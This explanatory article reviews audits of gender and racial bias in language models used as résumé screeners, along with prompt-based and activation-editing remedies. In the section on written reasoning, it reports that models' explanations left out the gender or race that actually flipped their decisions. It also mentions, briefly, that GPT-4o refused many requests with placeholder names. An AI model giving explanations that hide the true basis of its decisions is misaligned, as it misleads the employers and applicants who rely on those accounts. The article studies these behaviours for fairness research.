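An image of a woman pope would clearly conflict with the first principle. The second principle could also apply to a rule that varies gender only for open prompts such as "CEO", because the order's definition of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". Such a rule would be easier to defend if Google disclosed it to users, as it does in Translate with a message that the translations are gender-specific.

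The order defines the models it covers as those that generate "natural-language responses", although its first example concerns pictures. It left the budget office to specify how agencies should decide whether to apply the principles to other kinds of AI, such as image generators.

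## Language models as résumé screeners

The US order is based on the complaint that developers have overcorrected their models. Hiring is a good place to test that complaint, because researchers can give a language model the same résumé under a man's and a woman's name and compare the decisions. Employers no longer need ten years of their own records to automate screening, as Amazon did. They can give a general-purpose language model a job advert and a résumé and ask whether to interview the applicant. Such a model isn't trained on a record of who was hired, so a preference for men or women must come from the general text in its training data, its developers' later adjustments or the wording of the request.

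In most audits of recent models, women do slightly better than men with the same résumé. But some of these models suggest lower pay for women, and some give Black men lower scores than anyone else.

### The reversal of the callback gap

Economists devised tests with made-up résumés to study human employers. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported sending such résumés in response to job adverts in Boston and Chicago. Those with typically White names got 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. A recruiter would notice two copies of one résumé, so experiments on people usually have to vary other details too. A language model processes each request separately, so researchers can change only the name and repeat the test thousands of times.

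In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) built 48,048 pairs of applicant profiles for about 6,000 real adverts for entry-level jobs in the United States. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history and age, and names typical of the same race, but one had a man's name and the other a woman's. Each of 13 language models played a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview.

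The gap depends only on the pairs in which the two applicants got different answers. If b is the number of pairs in which only the man got a callback, and c the number in which only the woman did, then

gap = (b − c) / number of pairs

For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, this is (1,750 − 827) / 48,048, or 1.92 percentage points in favour of men. If gender made no difference, b and c would differ only by chance. McNemar's test checks this by calculating

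(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Chance alone pushes this figure above 3.84 only about one time in twenty. GPT-3.5-turbo's figure is 330, while Gemini-2.5-flash's is 0.04.

| Model | Callback rate | Only the man | Only the woman | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 1,750 | 827 | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | 1,137 | 3,926 | 5.80 for women |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57% | 597 | 1,484 | 1.85 for women |
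| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 3,097 | 3,503 | 0.84 for women |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 819 | 1,016 | 0.41 for women |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51% | 834 | 1,087 | 0.53 for women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 45% | 1,873 | 1,886 | none |
| GPT-oss-120b | 45% | 1,681 | 2,008 | 0.68 for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46% | 1,991 | 3,008 | 2.12 for women |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | 1,200 | 1,502 | 0.63 for women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 81% | 1,738 | 1,684 | none |
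| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | 499 | 586 | 0.18 for women |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 1,208 | 1,531 | 0.67 for women |

Only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men. Ten of the twelve later models favoured women, though Gemma's gap is small enough to be a chance result among 13 tests.

Most of the gaps would be hard to notice in practice. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which called back only a quarter of all applicants, roughly 28% of women and 22% of men, for a four-fifths ratio of 0.79. GPT-3.5-turbo called back 91% of applicants, so it hardly screened them, and its ratio was 0.98. It rejected about 10% of women and 8% of men, a proportionally larger gap than in callbacks.

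A model with no average gap between men and women may still respond to names. GPT-5.4-mini gave the two applicants different answers in 7% of pairs, but it favored men and women about equally often. Gemma gave different answers in only 2% of pairs. Gender need not explain all of these cases, because any change of name can change a close decision. Still, an applicant who misses an interview because of a name has a reasonable complaint, even if the averages for men and women are equal.

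### Post-training as an explanation

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In post-training, they train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its answers, partly to make prejudiced answers less likely. Gao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-turbo reproduced a historical preference in its pretraining text, and that post-training overcorrected later models, giving them the opposite preference.

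The results for race fit this explanation. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured applicants with typically White names by 2.12 points. Later models either favoured applicants with typically Black names, by up to 3.01 points, or showed no significant gap. One change in how developers train models could have reversed both the gender and race gaps. The reversal also appears in models from several companies.

However, Gao and colleagues infer this cause from the pattern and do not test it. GPT-3.5-turbo had been through post-training too, and the later models differ from it in size and pretraining text. The "before" half of the comparison is a single model from 2023, and even its preference for men is uncertain. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 361,000 made-up résumés from 0 to 100 and gave women 0.45 points more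 than men. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, and Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no rather than a score. The preference for men may therefore have depended on the request as much as on the model's age.

Some indirect support comes from embedding models, which turn a job advert and each résumé into lists of numbers and rank the résumés by how close their numbers are to the advert's. Researchers at the University of Washington found that three of these models favoured women's names only 11% of the time. Embedding models don't generally go through the post-training that shapes a chatbot's answers, so one might expect them to keep more of the gender bias in their training data.

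A direct test would compare the same model before and after post-training. Meta publishes many of its Llama models in both forms, so researchers could give each version the same pairs of profiles and compare the probability of a "yes" for the man and the woman.

### Choosing between two candidates

A model may treat men and women almost equally when it sees one résumé at a time, yet clearly favour women when it has to choose between them. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two résumés for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, then repeated the test with the names swapped. Across 70 professions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 significantly favoured women.

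Swapping the names gives a minimum for how often the name changed the model's choice. If a model picks the better résumé both times, it picks one man and one woman. The share of women chosen can move away from 50% only through pairs in which the model picks the woman twice or the man twice. For women to reach 56.9%, the pairs in which the woman was picked twice must outnumber those in which the man was picked twice by about 14% of all pairs. The name therefore changed the result in at least about one pair in seven.

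When Rozado had the models rate the same résumés one at a time, from 1 to 10, the gender gap was negligible, and no model showed a significant difference. A forced choice between two candidates can magnify a very slight preference, because that preference decides every case in which they are otherwise nearly equal. The same model may therefore show almost no gender gap when an employer uses its scores to set a cutoff, but a substantial one when the employer uses it to pick between two finalists.

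The order of the résumés mattered more than the names. The models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time, a 27-point lead over the second, while women led men by 14 points. An employer who always listed candidates alphabetically would favor people whose names begin with A.

The preference also depended on whether the outcome was good or bad for the person chosen. In a second experiment, *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) tested 20 models on decisions with good outcomes, including promotions, loans and university places, and bad ones, including layoffs, evictions and deportations. The models chose women for 56.4% of the good outcomes and men for 51.3% of the bad ones. If the models had simply rated women as better candidates, the two figures should have been about the same.

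Other forced choices have produced far more extreme results. In *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025), several mid-sized open models chose between a man and a woman described as equally qualified for each of 332,044 real Indian job adverts. Gemma picked the woman 87.3% of the time and Ministral only 1.4%. The models had little except gender to go on, which may explain the extremes. Ministral dates from late 2024, so not every recent model favours women on every test.

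### Japanese résumés and stereotyped job adverts

Most audits use English résumés and American names, so the preference for women might have been specific to that language and those names. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) rewrote 60 real, anonymous résumés in the standard Japanese format, the *rirekisho*, and paired each with 12 men's and 12 women's names. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the candidates in Japanese from 1 to 10. Women scored 0.162 points higher than men on average. The gap was largest for GPT-4o and not statistically significant for Llama 3.3.

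Removing the name eliminated nearly the whole gap, as one would expect when the two résumés are otherwise identical. A paired-résumé test can't detect discrimination through proxies such as hobbies or verb choice, because it keeps them the same in both résumés. GPT-4o also unexpectedly refused to answer 42% of the requests in which a placeholder replaced the name.

A general preference for women can exist alongside old stereotypes about occupations. The models Rozado tested preferred women in all 70 professions, though not significantly for carpenters. The preference was stronger in professions where more US workers are women (a correlation of 0.48).

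In Kitahara and Yamaguchi's *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), the stereotype was strong enough to put women at a disadvantage. Six small models rated how well a job suited a candidate whose profile stated a gender. Women got lower ratings for jobs whose adverts used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and adverts with words such as "collaborative" and "supportive" partly reversed this. The job titles changed along with the wording, from "Regional Director" to "Patient Care Coordinator", so rewording an advert for a director might not have the full effect. An audit that tested only one kind of advert could have shown a bias in either direction, depending on the kind it used.

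### Lower pay for women

Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked seven models three separate questions about 120 real, anonymous résumés: how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them, and how much to pay them. Women were 14% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé, and the models generally rated them as more qualified. Yet every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women lower pay on average.

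The overall pay gap across industries was under 3 cents on the dollar. The largest gap in any one industry was 11 cents, for Mistral in consulting. The experiments come from a 2024 master's thesis that tested seven models, including GPT-3.5 and three versions of Llama 2. Newer models have long since replaced all seven.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, ran a much larger test of salary estimates. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, for men and women from six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with training in fairness. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the men's versions, by $756 to $2,715 a year, or 0.98% to 2.82% of the women's average. The gap appeared in each of the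 six groups.

The men's and women's versions differed in their descriptive words as well as their names, so this did not test names alone. The men were "decisive" or "technical", for example, and the women "empathetic" or "nurturing". To separate the two effects, Keita and colleagues also combined the men's names with the women's words, and the reverse, for 300 of the résumés. They did this with four models, because OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5. The table shows how much each change raised the salary estimate. "Name" includes the title and pronouns, such as "Mr" and "he/him".

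| Model | Recruiter: man's name | Recruiter: men's words | Senior expert: man's name | Senior expert: men's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | no clear effect | 1.03% | no clear effect | 1.49% |
| DeepSeek | 1.47% | 1.03% | no clear effect | 1.51% |
| Llama | 1.33% | 2.34% | 1.99% | 1.68% |
| Mistral | 1.19% | 2.48% | no clear effect | 2.85% |

The words raised the estimate in all eight cases, and the name raised it in four. In those four, the words accounted for roughly 40% to 70% of the total gap. These shares are approximate because there were only 300 résumés.

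Some of the wording's effect may be reasonable, because the men's list included "senior manager" and "board committee chair" while the women's had "people manager" and "team lead", and an employer might well pay a board committee chair more. But the wording can't explain the whole gap, which remained in all ten combinations when both versions said "business leader", although it was statistically clear in only six.

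The wording of the question also matters. Keita and colleagues told the models to "predict" the candidate's salary. Women in the United States earn less than men on average, so a slightly lower figure for a woman could be an accurate forecast. It becomes discrimination when an employer uses the forecast as an offer. Gerszberg and colleagues asked the models what salary they would offer, which is a request for a recommendation, and most still gave women less.

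The callback and pay results are compatible. Gao and colleagues and Keita and colleagues both tested Llama-3.1-8B, which gave women slightly more callbacks than men with the same qualifications but estimated a lower salary when only the name and pronouns were changed to a woman's. Keita and colleagues draw a similar contrast with an experiment by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, in which realistic details about the employer led to gaps of up to 12 points in favour of interviewing Black and female candidates, despite instructions against bias.

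All five of Keita and colleagues' models date from 2023 and 2024. The callback gap nearly vanished in some newer models. The pay gap may have too, but neither study of pay can show whether it did.

### Race and gender together

An and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5 shows how an average for women or for Black applicants can hide what happens to a smaller group. The résumés were for 20 kinds of entry-level job, and each had a name typical of a White or Black man or woman. These are the differences in score from White men with similar résumés:

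| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | −0.303 |
| Women | +0.223 | +0.379 |

Black men scored lowest and Black women highest. Averaging the columns nearly cancels out these differences, leaving Black applicants only about 0.07 points behind White applicants, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. An auditor who checked race alone might have concluded that there was no problem.

The model mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so an average difference of a third of a point out of 100 means that a few applicants moved a whole step, for instance from 75 to 80. If an employer accepts everyone with at least 80 points, about 35% of applicants pass. Compared with similar White men, the chance of passing is 1.7 percentage points higher for Black women, 1.4 higher for White women and 1.4 lower for Black men.

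An and colleagues later extended the test to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, and published the results in PNAS Nexus in 2025. According to the researchers' own summary for VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), all five models gave women higher scores, and most gave Black men lower scores than White men.

These findings are compatible with Gao and colleagues' result that later models tend to favour Black applicants, because a large advantage for Black women could outweigh a disadvantage for Black men. Gao and colleagues tested all four groups, but they report only one overall gap for gender and one for race, so their figures don't show whether this happened.

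The embedding models that the University of Washington researchers tested never favoured Black men's names over White men's. A recruiter making the final decision may not correct such a bias. In another experiment at the university, 528 people chose among male job candidates of different races. They showed little bias when they chose on their own, but when they saw suggestions from a simulated AI system, they copied the bias in them.

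The cancellation can be complete. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and a model selects these numbers:

| | White | Black | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 60 | 40 | 50% |
| Women | 40 | 60 | 50% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% | |

Men and women have equal selection rates, and so do White and Black applicants, so the four-fifths ratio is 1 for both gender and race. But White women and Black men are selected at only two-thirds the rate of White men and Black women.

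### Searching for badly treated subgroups

In 2018 the computer scientists Michael Kearns, Seth Neel, Aaron Roth and Zhiwei Steven Wu named this problem "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to get a desired result. They proposed to check a large collection of subgroups instead of one characteristic at a time. For equal selection rates, their requirement is that every subgroup in the collection satisfies

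share of all applicants × |subgroup's selection rate − overall selection rate| ≤ γ

where γ is a small tolerance that the auditor chooses. In the example, men as a whole get 0.5 × 0, or zero. Black men get 0.25 × 0.10, or 0.025, so a tolerance of 0.01 would expose the problem.

The formula multiplies by the subgroup's size because small samples are unreliable. If a model has a 50% chance of selecting each member of a subgroup and only ten apply, the observed selection rate will be at most 30% or at least 70% about a third of the time. Without the multiplication, an auditor who checked hundreds of tiny subgroups would raise many false alarms. The multiplication also weakens protection for small minorities. For a subgroup with 0.5% of the applicants, the formula's result can never exceed 0.005, so at a tolerance of 0.01 the model could reject every member and still pass.

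The number of subgroups grows very quickly with the number of characteristics. Ten yes-or-no characteristics give 1,024 complete combinations, so an employer with 1,000 applicants has less than one person in each on average. An auditor may also want to check broader subgroups, such as women over 50 of any race. Each characteristic can then be present, absent or ignored, which gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, subgroups. A computer can check that many, but 30 characteristics give about 200 trillion subgroups.

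Kearns and colleagues therefore audit a model by training a second model to predict, from the protected characteristics alone, whom the first selects. If a rule such as "Black and male" picks out people whose selection rate differs from the average, it identifies a subgroup to examine. They proved that finding the worst violation is as hard as a general learning problem that no known method solves efficiently in every case. In practice, auditors use ordinary learning algorithms, which often work but may miss a subgroup. Such an audit can show that a model is unfair on the data examined, but finding no violation is weaker evidence that the model is fair.

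The same search can guide training. One algorithm looks for the most accurate model, and another finds the subgroup with the worst violation. The first algorithm is then penalized for that violation in the next round. This resembles the adjustable penalties that Zhao and colleagues used to limit gender ratios in pictures, except that the second algorithm must also find which limits matter.

Small samples are much less of a problem in a paired-résumé test of a language model, because researchers can invent as many résumés as they need for a group such as Black women over 50, while an employer has a fixed number of real applicants. Researchers still have to choose which characteristics to test and signal them convincingly. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the groups in their résumés, the models named the intended group in only 8% of answers for the White versions and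 48% for the Native American ones. Invented résumés also won't show how a model treats the career breaks and unusual job titles of real applicants.

### Correcting one gap at a time

Closing one gap can hurt a group that was already badly off. With the same selection rates as before but more White applicants than Black ones, the model selects 56% of men and 44% of women, while the rates for White and Black applicants remain equal. To close the gender gap and still fill its 500 places, the employer raises every woman's chance of selection by six percentage points and lowers every man's by six.

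| | Applicants | Selected before | Selected after |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 60% | 54% |
| White women | 400 | 40% | 46% |
| Black men | 100 | 40% | 34% |
| Black women | 100 | 60% | 66% |
| All men | 500 | 56% | 50% |
| All women | 500 | 44% | 50% |

The correction gives women and men equal selection rates, as the employer intended. It also raises the rate for White women and keeps the rates for White and Black applicants equal. But the rate for Black men falls from 40% to 34%, and the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates grows from 20 to 32 percentage points.

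Under Kearns and colleagues' formula, the largest violation before the correction was 0.04, for White men and White women. Afterwards it is 0.016 for all four groups, which is within a tolerance of 0.02. The violation falls because most applicants are now closer to the average, so an employer should also look directly at the rates of small groups that it has reason to worry about.

With only four groups, the employer could instead set a separate adjustment for each and bring each group's rate to 50%. This works as long as each group has enough applicants to measure its rate. It becomes impractical as the employer adds age, disability and other characteristics. It also uses race and gender even more explicitly than a single correction does.

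Equalising one decision can also leave another unequal. If an employer adjusted Llama-3.1-8B to give men and women the same number of callbacks, women would lose their small advantage at that stage but keep the lower salary estimates, leaving them worse off than before the correction. Employers should therefore test callbacks, scores and pay separately, using the exact model and prompt they plan to use, since changing either can reverse the gap.

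Hiding names is more promising than correcting each gap separately, because a name can affect both callbacks and pay, and can signal race as well as gender. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", and gave each label equally often to the men's and women's résumés, the gender gap disappeared in every model. Hiding names would not have removed the gap in Keita and colleagues' salary estimates, because the descriptive words raised the men's estimates even under a woman's name.

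## Anti-bias instructions and edits inside the model

A résumé with the name hidden still contains other clues to gender, such as descriptive words. An employer could also tell the model to ignore gender, or engineers could try to remove information about gender from the numbers the model computes with. Engineers first tried such edits on word vectors, years before anyone used chatbots to screen résumés.

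### Subtracting gender from word vectors

A word vector represents a word as a list of numbers. An algorithm derives the numbers from the contexts in which the word appears, so words with similar uses get similar vectors. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied vectors of 300 numbers derived from Google News articles. Subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", but also as subtracting "homemaker" from "computer programmer".

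The researchers took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and calculated the difference between the two vectors in each pair. A single direction, g, accounted for most of these differences. To make a word w neutral, they subtracted its component along g:

w′ = w − (w · g) g

Here w · g is the dot product, which multiplies the matching numbers of two vectors and adds the results. They then rescaled w′ to length 1.

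In an invented example with only two numbers per word, "she" is (0.8, 0.6) and "he" is (−0.8, 0.6). They differ only in the first number, so g is (1, 0). "Nurse" is (0.6, 0.8), and its component along g is 0.6. Subtracting it leaves (0, 0.8), which rescales to (0, 1). The dot product also measures how similar two words are:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Nurse" and "she" | 0.96 | 0.6 |
| "Nurse" and "he" | 0 | 0.6 |

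Bolukbasi and colleagues left about 6,400 words unneutralised because they are gendered by definition. They also adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word was equally similar to both. This adjustment loses some information, because "grandfather" has a meaning that "grandmother" lacks, as in "to grandfather a regulation".

Most raters judged 19% of the top 150 she–he analogies in the word vectors to be stereotyped before the edit, and 6% after it. Scores on standard tests of word meaning barely changed.

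Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much of the gender information remained after the edit. To illustrate why, suppose each word in the example has a third number, which is higher for words that appear in texts about caring for people. "Nurse" is now (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) and "engineer" is (−0.6, 0.64, −0.48). The edit turns them into (0, 0.8, 0.6) and (0, 0.8, −0.6). Neither word then leans towards "she" or "he", but "nurse" is still close to "caregiver" and "teacher" and far from "engineer".

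Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender associations and used an algorithm to sort them into two clusters by similarity alone. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. The table shows how often each method matched a word's original association, where guessing would give 50%. The second edit gathers gender information into one number per word during training, so that users can drop it.

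| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters, Bolukbasi and colleagues' edit | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Clusters, second edit | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier, Bolukbasi and colleagues' edit | 98.3% | 88.9% |
| Classifier, second edit | 98.7% | 96.5% |

Gonen and Goldberg warn that a résumé classifier could still learn from stereotypical words to prefer men, much as Amazon's scorer learned to from verbs. Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed such indirect associations, for instance between "receptionist" and "softball", but had not measured how many remained across the vocabulary.

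### Telling a model to ignore gender

The simplest remedy is to tell the language model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four anti-bias instructions on 111 real IT résumés under names typical of Black and White men and women. One was a short reminder that discrimination is illegal, and another warned against discriminating for or against disadvantaged groups. A third asked the model to check for hidden assumptions, and the last was a long statement of fair hiring principles.

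Most gaps in interview rates were close to zero with a simple prompt, as earlier studies had found. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only about the top 10% of candidates. Although the instructions against bias stayed in the prompt, the gaps, averaged over the four instructions, rose to as much as 12 percentage points. They favoured women and Black candidates and were generally larger for race than for gender.

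Individual instructions sometimes did worse than the average. With Meta's details and the strict selection rule, Gemini 2.5 Flash selected 36% of men and 50% of women for interview when given the longest instruction, which warned against favouring any group. GPT-4o, told to check for hidden assumptions, selected 6.3% of men and 12.6% of women. That gap is about six points, but women were twice as likely to get an interview. When few candidates are selected, auditors should look at the ratio as well as the difference.

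It is unclear why realistic details bring the gaps back. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity statements on Meta's careers page were the cause, but deleting them left gaps of similar size. A description of Palantir, with a job in Texas, also produced gaps in favour of women and Black candidates. The prompts lacked the detailed job requirements found in real adverts, so the gaps might differ in practice. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, and some show almost no preference for women.

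Other studies also found instructions unreliable. Hoffstedde and colleagues instructed five models, in Japanese, to ignore the candidate's name and gender and not to infer gender from the name. Women's average advantage on the ten-point scale fell only from 0.162 to 0.137 points, a change that could easily be chance. The study tested only one wording, so another might work better. Gerszberg and colleagues asked models to explain their reasoning or added a statement encouraging diversity, and neither consistently reduced bias. Asking for reasoning also made the models 15% to 26% less likely to hire anyone. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports that no prompting strategy worked consistently across models.

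### What the written reasoning leaves out

An employer may not be able to detect the bias by reading a model's explanations. In conditions where the decisions showed a clear gap, Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them. They found no explanation that mentioned race or gender. They then examined the explanations for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and again found no mention of either.

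In one case, the model read a résumé describing a career in military IT. It called the skills transferable and recommended an interview when the candidate was named Tamika Williams, but rejected the same résumé when the name was Todd Baker, partly for a lack of experience at modern technology companies. Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who saw only that one.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on the same résumés. They counted a bias as unmentioned if the model gave the attribute as a reason in at most 30% of the responses where the decision changed. Five models had an unmentioned preference for women, of about 3 to 5 points. The other two, Gemma 3 12B and Grok 4.1 Fast, mentioned gender more often, though a statement that gender was not a factor also counted as a mention. The unmentioned bias that Karvonen and Marks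 found is therefore common but not universal. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* found only a modest correlation, mostly below 0.6, between bias in five models' reasoning steps and bias in their answers.

### Setting gender to its midpoint

An instruction doesn't remove information about gender from the model, and equal results don't show that the information is absent. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave models 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. Approval rates were equal, but the difference between the two versions inside the models grew through most of the processing. When the researchers amplified this difference at certain points, many decisions flipped. Their study concerned race, but a similar mechanism could explain how a gender gap returns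 when the prompt changes.

Karvonen and Marks therefore edited the model's activations. A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. These numbers, the activations, change as they pass through a series of layers. The edit has four steps, which the researchers carried out separately for each layer:

1. Run the model on texts about men and on texts about women, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages m and f.
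2. Subtract m from f, and divide each number in the result by how much that number usually varies. Rescale the result to length 1 to get the gender direction, u.
3. Calculate the midpoint between the groups along that direction: b = ½(m · u + f · u).
4. Whenever the model runs, replace each activation v with v′ = v − (v · u − b) u.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers, which vary equally. The average is (1, 2) for men and (4, 6) for women. The difference is (3, 4), so u is (0.6, 0.8). Along this direction, men average 2.2 and women 7.2, and the midpoint is 4.7. The edit sets every input's component along u to 4.7. A new activation of (5, 5) has a component of 7, so the edit moves it back by 2.3, to (3.62, 3.16).

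Bolukbasi and colleagues set the gender component to zero instead. In this example, zero lies well outside the usual range of 2.2 to 7.2. Karvonen and Marks found that zeroing the component stopped the two Gemma-3 models from giving valid answers, while setting it to the midpoint worked.

They derived the directions from short invented scenarios and applied them to real résumés, and they removed race in the same way. The table shows the gender gap in interview rates, in percentage points averaged over the four instructions, and each model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

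| Model | Simple prompt | Meta's details | Meta's details, after the edit | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.3 for men | 6.8 for women | 2.4 for women | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.2 for women | 0.3 for women | 0.5 for men | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.2 for women | 2.0 for women | 1.1 for women | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.9 for women | 2.6 for women | 0.7 for women | 73.2% | 69.5% |

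Mistral's race gap fell further, from 11.6 points to 0.6. Across all the tests, the remaining gaps were typically under 1 point and always under 2.5.

These averages make the edit look more reliable than it was. Gemma-3 12B's average of 0.7 points includes a gap of 5.4 points in favor of women under one instruction and a gap of 3.2 points in favor of men under another. Some of this variation may be due to chance, because each gap is based on only about 222 decisions for men and 222 for women.

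The edit also changed the overall interview rate. With Meta's details, Gemma-3 12B originally selected 52% of men and 55% of women for interview. Removing only the effect of gender should have left the overall rate near those figures, but it rose to 67%. Mistral's fell from 40% to 33%. An employer that adopts such an edit should check whether the model still selects suitable people, which this study did not measure.

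In the main experiment, the versions of a résumé differed only in names and pronouns, so deleting those would have closed the gap completely without reducing the model's general ability. An edit is worth any loss of ability only if it also handles the other clues to a candidate's gender or race. Karvonen and Marks tested this for race by removing the names and adding an affiliation with either a historically Black university or a mostly White one. Mistral favoured the first group by 7.6 points before the edit and the second by about 1 point after it. This is encouraging, but nobody has shown that the gender edit similarly reduces bias from clues such as women's colleges or the word "empathetic".

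### Edits on other tasks

Researchers disagree about how well a direction learned on one task works on another. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) used university admissions decisions to find how two models represent race in their activations, then removed that representation during hiring decisions. This reduced a measure of bias by 63% in Gemma but did not meaningfully reduce it in Llama 3.2. Nguyen and Tan conclude that engineers will probably have to tailor edits to each task.

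*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) reports better results. In most settings, edits learned on one dataset reduced racial bias on another. But the gains came mainly from removing the direct effect of race, and less from removing its effects through correlated features. Gonen and Goldberg found the same weakness in word vectors.

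Changing one behaviour can also change others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) covers 67 behaviours in three models and finds widespread side effects. The similarity between two directions explained at most 23% of these effects, so engineers can't rule out side effects just by checking that the gender direction differs from, say, the politeness direction.

Successfully changing the gender in a sentence can still leave the stereotype in place. In *LoRA for Gender-Inclusive Rewriting and Activation Steering for Counter-Narrative Generation* (2026), a model with edited activations responded to the claim "Boys are careless" by writing that people of all gender identities lack awareness and responsibility.

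### Acmite's selective adapter

Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Acmite*, describe a method that changes the model only when a request resembles a known stereotype. They collected 3,953 stereotypes and paired each with a fair alternative. For the stereotype that women lack technical competence, the alternative describes competence as a matter of individual skill.

They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that modifies the model while leaving the original intact. Training minimises

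anchor + λ₁ × influence + λ₂ × direction

The first term keeps the model's answers close to neutral reference answers. The influence term measures how much adding a stereotype to the request changes the next-word probabilities, and the direction term compares those probabilities with the ones the fair alternative produces. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each penalty.

Lan and colleagues measure such changes with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p ln(p/q) over all possible words, where p is a word's probability with the stereotype and q is its probability without it. Suppose "he" and "she" each have a probability of 50% without the stereotype, and 80% and 20% with it. The divergence is then 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. It is zero if adding the stereotype changes nothing.

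Another program compares each request with the stored stereotypes and switches the adapter on if the similarity reaches 0.60. The first two columns below show how often each model preferred the stereotyped version of a sentence in the CrowS-Pairs test, where 50% is ideal. The other columns show the average score on three tests covering science, mathematics and physical common sense.

| Model | Stereotyped choices before | After | General score before | After |
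|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 59.1% | 55.6% | 73.1 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.5% | 56.3% | 68.2 | 68.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.4% | 59.4% | 75.5 | 74.3 |

The improvement is modest, and all three models still show a bias toward stereotypes. The switch is useful, though, because Phi-4-mini scored 76.9% on physical common sense when the adapter ran only on selected requests, compared with 69.2% when it was always on.

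Lan and colleagues did not measure the adapter's effect on hiring decisions. They selected a few examples of the models' writing, including one about tied job candidates. In that example, the original model added details that weren't in the request, and the adapted model used criteria unrelated to gender. But a résumé with a woman's name may not resemble any stored stereotype, in which case the adapter would stay off and the original model would make the decision. A lower similarity threshold would activate the adapter more often, but a threshold of 0.55 worsened Phi-4-mini's results for both stereotypes and common sense.

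### When gender is relevant, and who can edit

A doctor needs to know whether a patient with abdominal pain could be pregnant, or whether a patient has a prostate. Bolukbasi and colleagues preserved such facts by exempting a list of words from their edit, and their edited vectors still matched "she" with ovarian cancer and "he" with prostate cancer. Karvonen and Marks' edit changes the activations at every token in every layer, with no exemptions. Other parts of the activations may still carry a patient's sex, but they report only total MMLU scores, which could hide a loss of accuracy on the few questions that depend on the patient's sex.

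An operator can avoid this problem by using the edit for résumés and switching it off for medical questions, because the edit doesn't permanently change the model. This is harder with a general chatbot, which would have to detect when gender is relevant. Acmite's switch checks only whether a request resembles a stereotype, and a question about heart disease in women might resemble one but still need an answer specific to women.

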